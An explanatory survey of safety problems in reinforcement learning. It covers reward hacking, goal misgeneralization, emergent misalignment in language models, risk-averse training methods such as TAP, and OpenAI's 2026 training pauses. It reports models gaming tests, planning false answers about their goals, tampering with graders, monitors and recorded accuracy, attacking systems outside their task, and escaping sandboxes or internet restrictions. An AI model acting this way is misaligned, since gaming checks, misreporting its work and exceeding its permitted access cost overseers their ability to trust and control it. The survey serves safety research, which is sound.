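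Monitoring a model's behavior is also hard when a company trains on millions of episodes. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet when they should not have. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, still far too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them.

If a policy were transparent, engineers could check its goal directly instead of inferring it from behavior. The experiments on Sokoban came close to this, but in a small game where researchers could guess what to look for. In a language model, recovering even a goal that researchers planted is a research project. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, taught a model about exploitable errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit them, to study whether auditors could uncover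 the hidden objective.

### How a rare habit takes over

RL can quickly amplify reward hacking. Suppose a coding model can either work honestly, which passes the tests 60 percent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.6, or game the tests, which always earns 1.0. At the start, the model games the tests in only 1 percent of its attempts.

One standard training method, the natural policy gradient, has a simple form when the policy stores a separate number for each action in each state. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), the update is

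new probability of a = old probability of a × e^(η Q(a)) / z

Here Q(a) is the average return from action a, η (eta) is the step size, and z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. According to *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), this update is identical to multiplicative weights, a classic rule for learning from repeated choices.

Dividing the equation for gaming by the equation for honest work cancels z. With η equal to 1, each update multiplies the odds of gaming by e^(1.0 − 0.6), or e^0.4, which is about 1.49. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach e^(0.4n)/99 after n updates. Gaming becomes more likely than honest work at the twelfth update, when 0.4n first exceeds the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6.

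| Updates | Attempts that game the tests | Average score | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.60 | 59% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.62 | 57% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.68 | 48% |
| 12 | 55% | 0.82 | 27% |
| 16 | 86% | 0.94 | 8% |
| 20 | 97% | 0.99 | 2% |

An engineer who saw only the average score would conclude that training was going very well. Skalse and colleagues describe a similar pattern in real experiments, where the true reward first rises with the proxy and then collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

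Making the habit rarer at the start delays its growth surprisingly little. If the model initially games one attempt in a million, it becomes more likely than not to game an attempt at update 35. The habit can't grow if the model never tries gaming at all, because training can only reinforce actions that occur. That is a reason to worry about exploration and about capable models, which can think of more things to try.

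Catching some of the cheating may not be enough either. Suppose a checker catches a fraction p of cheating attempts and gives them zero reward. Cheating then earns 1 − p on average, so it still beats honest work unless the checker catches more than 40 percent of attempts. At 30 percent, cheating still takes over, but later, at update 46. Cheating has the largest advantage on tasks the model cannot yet do, and where honest work earns only 0.1, the checker would have to catch more than 90 percent of attempts.

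The example leaves out that a neural network shares parameters between situations, that real updates rely on noisy samples, and that honest work usually improves during training, which narrows the gap in reward between honest work and gaming. Even with these factors, training pushes the policy toward gaming as long as gaming earns more reward.

### The boat race

The best-known case of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People generally take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

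The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains the failure in terms of *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent rewards on the way to a goal so that it does not have to find the goal by luck. Carelessly chosen intermediate rewards can change which policy is best. Here, going in circles earned the highest score, so a better learning algorithm would have produced an agent that circled more efficiently.

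OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players instead, since the vast majority would try to finish the race. It also thought a very small amount of human feedback on whole episodes might have been enough. This kind of feedback later became the standard way to train language models, although rewards based on people's ratings also have problems.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

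The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal, even though the reward was correct and had always been for the coin.

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To allow for this, the group measured how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the visible coin apparently had some influence on it.

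Next, the group trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly improved the results, and doing it in more helped further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun. But the variety has to be of the right kind. The original 100,000 levels already differed in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to move well but not where to go.

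The researchers also tried to find out what the agent had learned instead. Its network had an *actor* output that chose moves and a *critic* output that predicted future reward and guided the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the final wall permeable. The critic gave its highest predictions just before the wall, but the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. The critic had apparently learned to associate the wall with reward, while the actor had learned to move right, so the same network contained two different substitutes for the coin.

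Agents in other experiments also learned substitutes for the intended objective. In a maze, a mouse trained with cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, so it had learned to seek the color rather than the shape.

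In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such preferences on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects placed in mazes. They scored each object using part of each agent's choices, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. The agents' behavior in new situations was therefore fairly coherent, even though they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training.

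In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw in theirs, so an engineer cannot safely assume that a network will favor the same kind of cue in every task. Brown and Young predicted many preferences with a simple model of how a few underlying values change during training. They also found that preferences from a first stage of training can survive a second stage with a different goal. This matters for language models, which go through several training stages, although the evidence so far comes from small mazes.

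### Training against the worst case

Adding varied levels works if designers know what to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked whether training could find the informative levels automatically.

Standard RL maximizes *expected value*, the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of training mazes and elsewhere in 1 percent. A policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the unusual mazes, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training in practice finds only an approximately best policy. If it tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, it can stop at the corner-running policy, which may then fail almost everywhere after deployment. The paper proves that this failure is possible whenever the share of levels that distinguish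 the two goals is no larger than the tolerated shortfall.

The alternative is to minimize *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets there:

regret(π, level) = best possible return in the level − return of π in the level

An *adversary*, a procedure for choosing training levels, selects those with the highest regret, and the policy trains on them. This is called *minimax regret* training because it minimizes the maximum regret. If the policy always runs to the corner, the adversary can choose levels with the cheese elsewhere until the policy learns to follow the cheese. The paper proves that if training gets within a given distance of the minimax solution, the policy's return will be within the same distance of the best possible return under any mix of the available levels.

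Choosing levels with high regret works better here than choosing those with the lowest return. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, and an adversary that selected levels for low return could waste training on them. These mazes have zero regret because no policy could do better.

The researchers tested both approaches in three grid worlds. With standard training, the policy pursued the wrong goal in two of the worlds until about 10 percent of the levels separated the goals, and in the third until about 1 percent did, so the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun does not apply everywhere. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1 percent of the levels separated the goals.

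The best version calculated the best possible return exactly and used an adversary that also edits levels. It worked in all three worlds for every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But exact calculations are rarely possible outside small games. In a more complex world with keys and chests, the same adversary did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best return from experience, because the estimates were biased and led it to the wrong levels.

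The method also works only if somebody can create the informative situations, which is easier in a maze than in a hospital, and if the reward is correct in those situations. If the reward is wrong in unusual cases, the adversary will keep training the policy on the mistake, so minimax regret addresses goal misgeneralization but not reward hacking.

### Cheating in language models

The most important evidence on reward hacking now comes from language models, because companies train them on many automatically graded tasks. The main finding is that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

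In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues ran RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, which the models could pass without solving the problem. Some models learned about the shortcuts from their prompts, and others from invented documents added to their earlier training. After RL had taught the models to use the shortcuts, they also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* notes that nobody had trained them to do this, and describes one model that planned a false answer to a question about its goals.

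Forbidding the shortcuts in the training prompt made the wider misbehavior worse. Researchers therefore proposed *inoculation prompting*, which tells a model during training that using a shortcut is acceptable in this setting. They hope the model will then learn a narrow habit instead of a general willingness to break rules.

#### The British replication

Outside researchers could not check the result directly because they had neither Anthropic's models nor its training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with public models at the UK government's AI Security Institute and reported it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, with competitive programming problems that had three possible shortcuts. One group of models received prompts that described the shortcuts, with instructions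 not to use them. The other group was trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the shortcuts, and its prompts contained no hints.

With hints in the prompts, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, despite the instruction. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The group then ran six tests of wider misbehavior. The table gives the overall average and the results of the test for whether a model will frame a colleague. The rows for prompts show some of the worst runs.

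| How the model learned of the shortcuts | Model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Prompts | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% |
| Prompts | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, two runs | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, two runs | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |

A single test, framing a colleague, accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the highest average, so the model's behavior did not worsen uniformly across tests. The same Olmo model also behaved slightly worse after the group trained it with the shortcuts disabled, so it is less certain how much cheating contributed. The evidence is clearer for the larger Olmo model, whose average rose significantly above that of its comparison run.

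Several results were null or contrary. The largest GPT-OSS model's misbehavior increased little with prompts. When prompts and documents were accidentally combined, it learned to cheat, but its misbehavior fell. For two of the models, the documents alone raised misbehavior before any RL, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help. In six runs with different instructions, the highest misbehavior rates on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. One run per instruction is too few to overturn the earlier finding, but the results are a reason not to rely on inoculation prompting alone.

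Golechha and colleagues also varied the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. In a pair of runs, the model cheated about as often under the higher penalty, but its written reasoning mentioned the cheating less often. The model would work on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submit a shortcut. The researchers do not claim that the penalty caused this difference. If it did, a safeguard meant to keep the model close to the original would also make cheating harder to detect from its reasoning.

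#### Hacker-Opus

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger describe a much larger experiment at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments that they knew were hackable. They regard the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, as a plausible stand-in for what ordinary training might have produced if the company had not worked hard to prevent and detect cheating.

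In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus attacked systems outside its assignment to obtain the answers, in one simulation even after describing the target as real. It also gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader. In some tests, the model interfered with the systems meant to score and monitor it. The starting version, before training on hackable tasks, never made unauthorized attacks, which is the strongest evidence that this training was responsible. The announcement gives no rates for these behaviors.

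Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or offered no way to gain reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode. They conclude that it seeks reward within each episode, which is a narrower aim than causing harm in general. But they say the problem is very hard to detect from ordinary tests of good behavior.

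They suggest that cheating in training may have contributed to recent incidents in which AI models attacked real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's own, more cautious assessment of four incidents with Claude models found that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. The company could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning, which did not become more common during RL. Cheating may still have contributed, especially to the recklessness, but Hacker-Opus, which shows what such training can do, does not establish that it caused those incidents.

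#### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this tendency before it causes harm. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders prefer one style of code and that the developer's leaders prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If the model follows the graders, the two copies will write different code, and the size of the difference measures how much the graders' supposed preferences affect its code.

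They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during RL, before any safety training. The difference in favor of the grader grew during training, while the differences between other authorities stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty. As a check, they tested a GPT-OSS model that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its average difference on one feature was 86 points, up from 33 for the unmodified model.

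Reward-seeking can lead to reward hacking when the grader is imperfect. It can also lead to goal misgeneralization, even with a perfect grader, because a model that has learned to do what the grader rewards may behave differently when nobody is grading.

#### Mitigations and current rates

Companies can address the source of the problem by repairing hackable tasks. Qi and colleagues recommend testing each environment for weaknesses, monitoring transcripts during training, and using inoculation prompting to limit the damage from any hacking that still occurs. They expect this work to become harder as models improve. Anthropic found that adding training tasks designed to teach good behavior reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on.

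Another approach restricts the training updates. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main directions of change in a model's parameters shifted much more in runs where the model learned to cheat than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions found in a clean run delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematics training and better preserved real performance. The delay is useful, particularly if engineers stop training in time, but the reward still favors the shortcut.

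The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December 2026 results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that tested agents in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can evidently train capable models that rarely cheat. A low rate is weaker evidence about a model's aims, because a reward-seeking model would also behave well if it recognized that the test penalized cheating.

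### Misleading cues, and what many steps add

Supervised models fail in a similar way. Højmark and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of disease. Like the right-hand end of the level for the CoinRun agent, the hospital was a cue that gave the right result throughout training.

Goal misgeneralization can also occur without RL, because a supervised model can learn the wrong objective from correct examples. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it output the question "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned to output at least one question first.

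Supervised learning has a looser counterpart to reward hacking, in which a model trained on wrong labels reproduces their errors. But supervised training does not make the model search for an unanticipated output that scores better than every example. The boat agent found its lagoon through that kind of search.

A wrong goal does more damage when an agent acts over many steps, because each action can build on the last. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past obstacles and repeatedly lost points. It kept following even though it could observe the losses, and it did much worse than an agent moving at random would have.

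Greater ability can make a policy with the wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans by predicting the effects of its actions. Better predictions would normally reduce its mistakes, but if its learned goal is wrong, they help it pursue that goal more effectively. Langosco and colleagues argue for this reason that a competent policy with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, which can cause only accidents. This depends on the setting, because a policy that crashes a lorry may do far more harm than one that pursues the wrong goal in a maze.

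A policy's own actions can also create the conditions that expose its wrong goal. In another game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent collected apples for reward and picked up shields to survive attacks by monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. The agent had reached an unfamiliar situation through its own success, which a classifier sorting a fixed set of photographs cannot do. Training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem because the agent then also experienced the period without monsters.

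## Harm during learning, and rare harm that averages hide

A policy can do harm even when its reward is correct and it is learning the intended goal. It learns that an action is bad by taking it and receiving a low reward, so it can cause harm before it learns to avoid that action.

A delivery robot that has never driven off a kerb has no data about what happens when it does, and may have to drive off one to find out. Deep RL works best where a system can try things easily and quickly and collect plenty of data, as Whittlestone and colleagues note, but streets and hospitals are poorly suited to this.

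A supervised model also makes many mistakes in training, but each one is only a wrong output that the training program compares with the right answer. If the model misreads a scan during training, no patient goes untreated as a result. People may have been harmed while the data was being collected, for instance because doctors missed a tumour, but training on that data adds no harm.

Rare dangers are especially hard to learn about safely through exploration. Suppose an action ends in disaster once in 1,000 attempts. After a policy has tried it 100 times, there is still about a 90 percent chance that no disaster has occurred. The policy needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of encountering at least one disaster, and those attempts will include three disasters on average.

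Engineers can put a check outside the network that blocks certain actions, so the policy never has to learn about them by experience. This works for dangers somebody has anticipated and can describe. Whittlestone and colleagues discuss a system that adjusts a building's energy use through so many small decisions that nobody could review them. Its designers could make it switch off and alert a person when some level crosses a threshold, but Whittlestone and colleagues doubt this would be enough oversight.

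### Learning in a simulator

The most common remedy is to let the policy make its mistakes in a simulator, but the dangers there may differ from those in the real world.

Engineers can write a simulator from the laws of physics and list its assumptions. They can also train a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, on recordings of the real world. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a world model's predictions lead to unsafe behavior.

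Errors accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a serious error, about 39 percent of 50-step predictions will contain at least one.

Optimization also favors actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 100 routes all take 60 minutes, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The route that looks best will appear to take about 47 minutes, because the lowest estimate is the one with the largest underestimate. For a robot, the route that looks best may be the one where an obstacle has dropped out of the model's predictions. A policy that learned from such predictions can keep their errors even if it no longer uses the model after deployment.

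Wang and colleagues add that a model may predict reward well and still discard information that matters for safety. Two situations can have the same expected reward but differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. When the model represents the world as unlabelled numbers, an engineer may be unable to see that the detail is missing.

### Learning from records and demonstrations

Offline RL avoids exploration by learning from old logs. A hospital could train a dosing policy on years of patient records without giving anybody an experimental dose. But if its doctors never gave more than 50 milligrams, the records contain no evidence of what 80 milligrams would do. The network will still output an estimate for 80, and a policy that picks the dose with the highest estimate may choose 80 because that estimate is too high. Engineers therefore usually keep the policy close to actions that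 appear in the logs, which also limits how far it can improve on the doctors.

Another option is to train the policy to copy a safe teacher. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) compared this with copying a teacher that ignored safety in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They tested a simple control problem, a simulated quadcopter, and a language model that handled customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to copy on new tasks.

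They explain this with the *Lipschitz constant*, which here measures how much the right behavior can change when the task changes slightly. For the control problem, they proved that under certain conditions this constant can be arbitrarily larger with a safety requirement than without one. As a rough illustration, a delivery drone's direct routes to two neighboring houses are almost the same, but if a no-fly zone lies in the way, the best safe route may pass left of the zone for one house and right of it for the other. A learner then needs more examples to know where the switch happens. The experiments studied imitation rather than RL, and they measured how far the copy's actions differed from the teacher's without counting accidents. The results still give a reason to doubt that safe behavior on training tasks will carry over to new ones.

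### Limits on expected cost

Constrained RL puts safety into the mathematics of training. Designers give the policy a reward for doing its task and a separate *cost* for harm. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the average return, C(π) is the average total cost, and d is the limit that the designers choose. A common way to solve this is to maximize

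J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where λ (lambda) is a price on harm. The training program raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

Designers can state how much harm they will accept, whereas a single reward makes them guess how many deliveries are worth one collision. They still have to define the cost, and a policy can exploit a badly defined cost just as it can a badly defined reward. The method also does not solve the exploration problem. In its basic form, λ rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so the limit is a target for the final policy and does not cap harm during training.

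Even a finished policy that respects the limit may cause disasters, because C(π) is an average. Suppose a scraped bumper is assigned a cost of 1, a fatal crash a cost of 10,000, and the limit is 0.1 per trip. One policy scrapes a bumper on one trip in ten and never does anything worse. Another never scrapes anything but kills somebody once in 100,000 trips. Both have an average cost of 0.1, so both meet the limit, although the second will kill about ten people over a million trips.

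Setting the limit at zero would rule out all measured harm, but often no useful policy can meet that limit, and no finite number of trips can confirm that a policy meets it. Designers can instead limit the probability of a disaster, or the average harm in the worst 1 percent of trips. These limits apply directly to rare, severe harm, but they require good estimates of rare events, for which there is the least data.

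### When the average favors the shortcut

A policy that occasionally causes harm can also earn more reward on average than a safer one. Suppose an office agent is asked to delete old files. In 90 percent of cases the files are useless, and in 10 percent somebody still needs them, but the agent can't tell which from the request. If it deletes the files at once, it earns 1.0 when they are useless and 0 when they are needed, for an average of 0.9. If it checks first, it always earns 0.85, because checking takes time.

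Deleting at once earns 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 on average, more than the 0.85 earned by checking first. Training that maximizes average reward will therefore teach the agent never to check. Over 1,000 requests, the files will be needed about 100 times, and the agent will destroy them every time. An agent that checked would never destroy needed files.

A limit on expected cost prevents harm only to the extent that the limit is strict. If each loss of needed files has a cost of 1, deleting without checking has an average cost of 0.10. With a limit of 0.05, the best allowed policy checks half the time, earns an average reward of 0.875 and destroys about 50 sets of needed files per 1,000 requests.

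If destroying needed files earned less than −0.5 instead of 0, checking would have the higher average, so one could say that the reward was wrong. But to set this penalty, the designers must first know roughly how common and how bad the danger is, and a mistake about either can reverse the result.

Averages hide rare harm in supervised learning too. A classifier that misses a disease present in 1 percent of scans can still be right 99 percent of the time. But engineers can count the rare scans in a fixed dataset and give them more weight. In RL, as the agent checks less often, it generates fewer training examples that could show the value of checking.

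### Training that gives more weight to the worst results

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) studies this problem in language model agents. It starts from GRPO, a standard RL method in which a model attempts the same task many times. GRPO scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average, and makes attempts with positive scores more likely.

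Their alternative, Tail-Aware Post-training or TAP, replaces the average with a quantity that falls sharply when some results are very bad:

R = (1/β) log E[e^(βr)]

Here r is the reward, E means the average over attempts, and β (beta) is a negative number that sets how strongly the method avoids risk. Economists call R the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed reward that a cautious person would accept in place of the gamble. With β at −2, deleting files at once has a certainty equivalent of about 0.75, so checking, at 0.85, is now better. With β close to 0, the certainty equivalent of deleting at once is close to its ordinary average of 0.90.

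In practice, TAP first standardizes the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and then gives attempt i the score

1 − G × e^(βzᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βzⱼ)

where zᵢ is its standardized reward and G is the number of attempts. Suppose the file agent makes ten attempts. Eight delete useless files at once, one deletes needed files, and one checks first.

| Attempt | Reward | GRPO score | TAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
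| Deletes at once, no harm (8 attempts) | 1.00 | +0.39 | +0.99 |
| Checks first (1 attempt) | 0.85 | −0.12 | +0.97 |
| Deletes at once, causes harm (1 attempt) | 0 | −2.97 | −8.87 |

GRPO discourages the check because the check's reward is slightly below the group's average, while TAP encourages it. The nine attempts that deleted at once have an average score of +0.01 under GRPO and −0.11 under TAP, so GRPO encourages immediate deletion and TAP discourages it.

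#### Tests on two benchmarks

Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 simulated office tasks in 64 areas of business. The requests are all harmless, but in about 12 percent of runs a hidden fact makes it disastrous to carry out the request directly. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete three old price tables, which sometimes contain 1,126 price decisions that exist nowhere else. The agent can discover this with one of its tools, but it can also delete all three tables with a single command without checking.

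The group also adapted CAPE-Bench, a set of paired tasks. The tasks in each pair differ only in a hidden fact, such as who owns a file, which determines whether the requested action breaks a rule. The group set the dangerous version to occur in 10 percent of cases. The table shows how often three small open models caused harm when the danger was present. The constrained method is GRPO with an added limit on the rate of harm.

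| Benchmark and model | Before RL | GRPO | Constrained GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 56.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 27.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 25.4% |

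Ordinary RL made every model more harmful, though the models also completed a larger share of safe tasks. TAP brought harm below the starting level in all six cases. Agents trained with TAP still completed most safe tasks. Their completion rates were within about five percentage points of GRPO's, except for OLMo on CAPE-Bench, where the rate was 74.6 percent with TAP and 84.6 percent with GRPO. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen learned to ask for permission first in almost every run, which explains why it recorded zero harm.

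The improvement is uneven, however. On SafeTask, OLMo's harm fell by only 3 points, and even the best agent caused harm in more than half of the dangerous cases. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

Constrained GRPO did worse than the untrained model everywhere. This is evidence against one implementation trained for only 20 or 40 steps, which may have given the penalty for harm little time to rise. It does not show that constrained RL fails in general.

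The group also multiplied GRPO's penalties by 8, but harm on SafeTask stayed above 94 percent for all three models, partly because of standardization. When one attempt in a group of 32 causes harm, its standardized score can't fall below about −5.6, however large the penalty, because a larger penalty also raises the standard deviation. This limits the penalty's effect but does not prove that a penalty must fail.

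SafeTask includes only tasks in which acting at once earned more on average than the best safe approach. For two of the three models, every request also ended with an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible. The experiments show what RL does when average reward favors a dangerous shortcut, but they do not measure how often commercial training has this flaw. The flaw is unlikely to be rare, since developers commonly want agents to be quick.

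Caution can also reduce average returns. In a simpler test with American investment returns from 1927 to 2025, GRPO learned to choose shares, which returned an average of 12.2 percent a year. TAP chose short-term government debt, which returned 3.3 percent. A pensioner might prefer TAP's choice more than a young saver would, so somebody has to decide for other people how much risk the policy should avoid.

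### Risky code during training

The disasters in SafeTask happen in a simulated office, but a model that learns to program usually runs its code on a real computer during training. A bad attempt can therefore do damage before the model is deployed.

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such behavior in eight small open models. The models trained on ordinary programming problems and earned reward for passing tests. The researchers also gave the models background information, for example that a file recorded their training accuracy and that developers might abandon a model that did poorly. They checked whether the submitted code did anything harmful, such as altering the recorded accuracy, deleting another model's files, using up the computer's memory or sending data elsewhere.

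Averaged over ten types of risk, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved in a risky way in 74.4 percent of training runs when its prompt contained only background information, with no instruction or hint to do harm. The other seven models scored between 3.3 and 29.2 percent under the same conditions. A run counted as risky if it contained even one harmful act, so these figures do not measure the share of a model's programs that were harmful.

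How a model receives the information can matter a lot. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B scored 3.3 percent when the information was in its prompt. When it worked as an agent and found the same information in a file next to the programming problem, it scored 84.2 percent.

These results show that models can do harm during RL, but they are weak evidence that RL teaches them to. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama for longer with a prompt that explicitly told it to leak data. When only correct code earned reward, the share of harmful programs fell quickly and stayed low. The model tended to write harmful code instead of a solution, so those programs failed the tests. A more capable model might solve the task and do harm in the same program, and so keep its reward. When the researchers added a reward for following instructions, harmful programs became more common, as expected, since the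 instructions asked for harm.

One precaution is to run the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Zhang and colleagues found that some sandboxes allow internet access by default and that several public training programs use no sandbox. Even a sealed sandbox does not stop a program from filling the disk or slowing the training run. Zhang and colleagues expect such incidents to be sporadic under current practice, because the behavior depends on particular background information.

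### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July, more capable models from OpenAI escaped a sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own risk framework. It used the pause to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. Axios pointed out that the company had paused only some of its work.

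Under the new rules, software inspects the internal activity of the most capable models at every token during RL with tools, and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. Staff are supposed to pause the run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Part of the monitoring relies on the models' written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reflect the real reasons for a model's behavior.

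OpenAI paused a second time a month later, after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped their use with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates this pause from September 20 to October 1 and reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.

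Neither incident shows that RL caused the agents to break out. The July incident happened during testing, when a model trained without RL could also have misused its tools. Reward hacking is a plausible contributor, but OpenAI did not identify it as a cause in its August announcement. The company did explain that it had considered frontier RL runs among its riskiest work because they can combine a very capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. An incident like the one in September could not happen during supervised training on a fixed dataset, because the model has no tools to use.

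## Feedback loops between a policy and its surroundings

Standard RL assumes that the reward and transition functions stay the same during training and deployment. That is reasonable for a chess program, because the rules of chess do not depend on how well anybody plays. But when people respond to a policy, their responses can change both functions. A policy that did well in testing may then face surroundings that it has helped to change.

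### One thermostat, three loops

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, and a smart thermostat can take part in all of them.

*Control feedback* is the loop in which a policy reacts to its surroundings. The thermostat does this when it switches the furnace on or off under a fixed rule.

*Behavioral feedback* changes the rule itself. If the room keeps overshooting to 22 degrees because the radiators stay hot after the furnace stops, a thermostat that learns from its results will start switching the furnace off earlier. A frozen policy has control feedback but no behavioral feedback, unless its developers collect the results and train a replacement.

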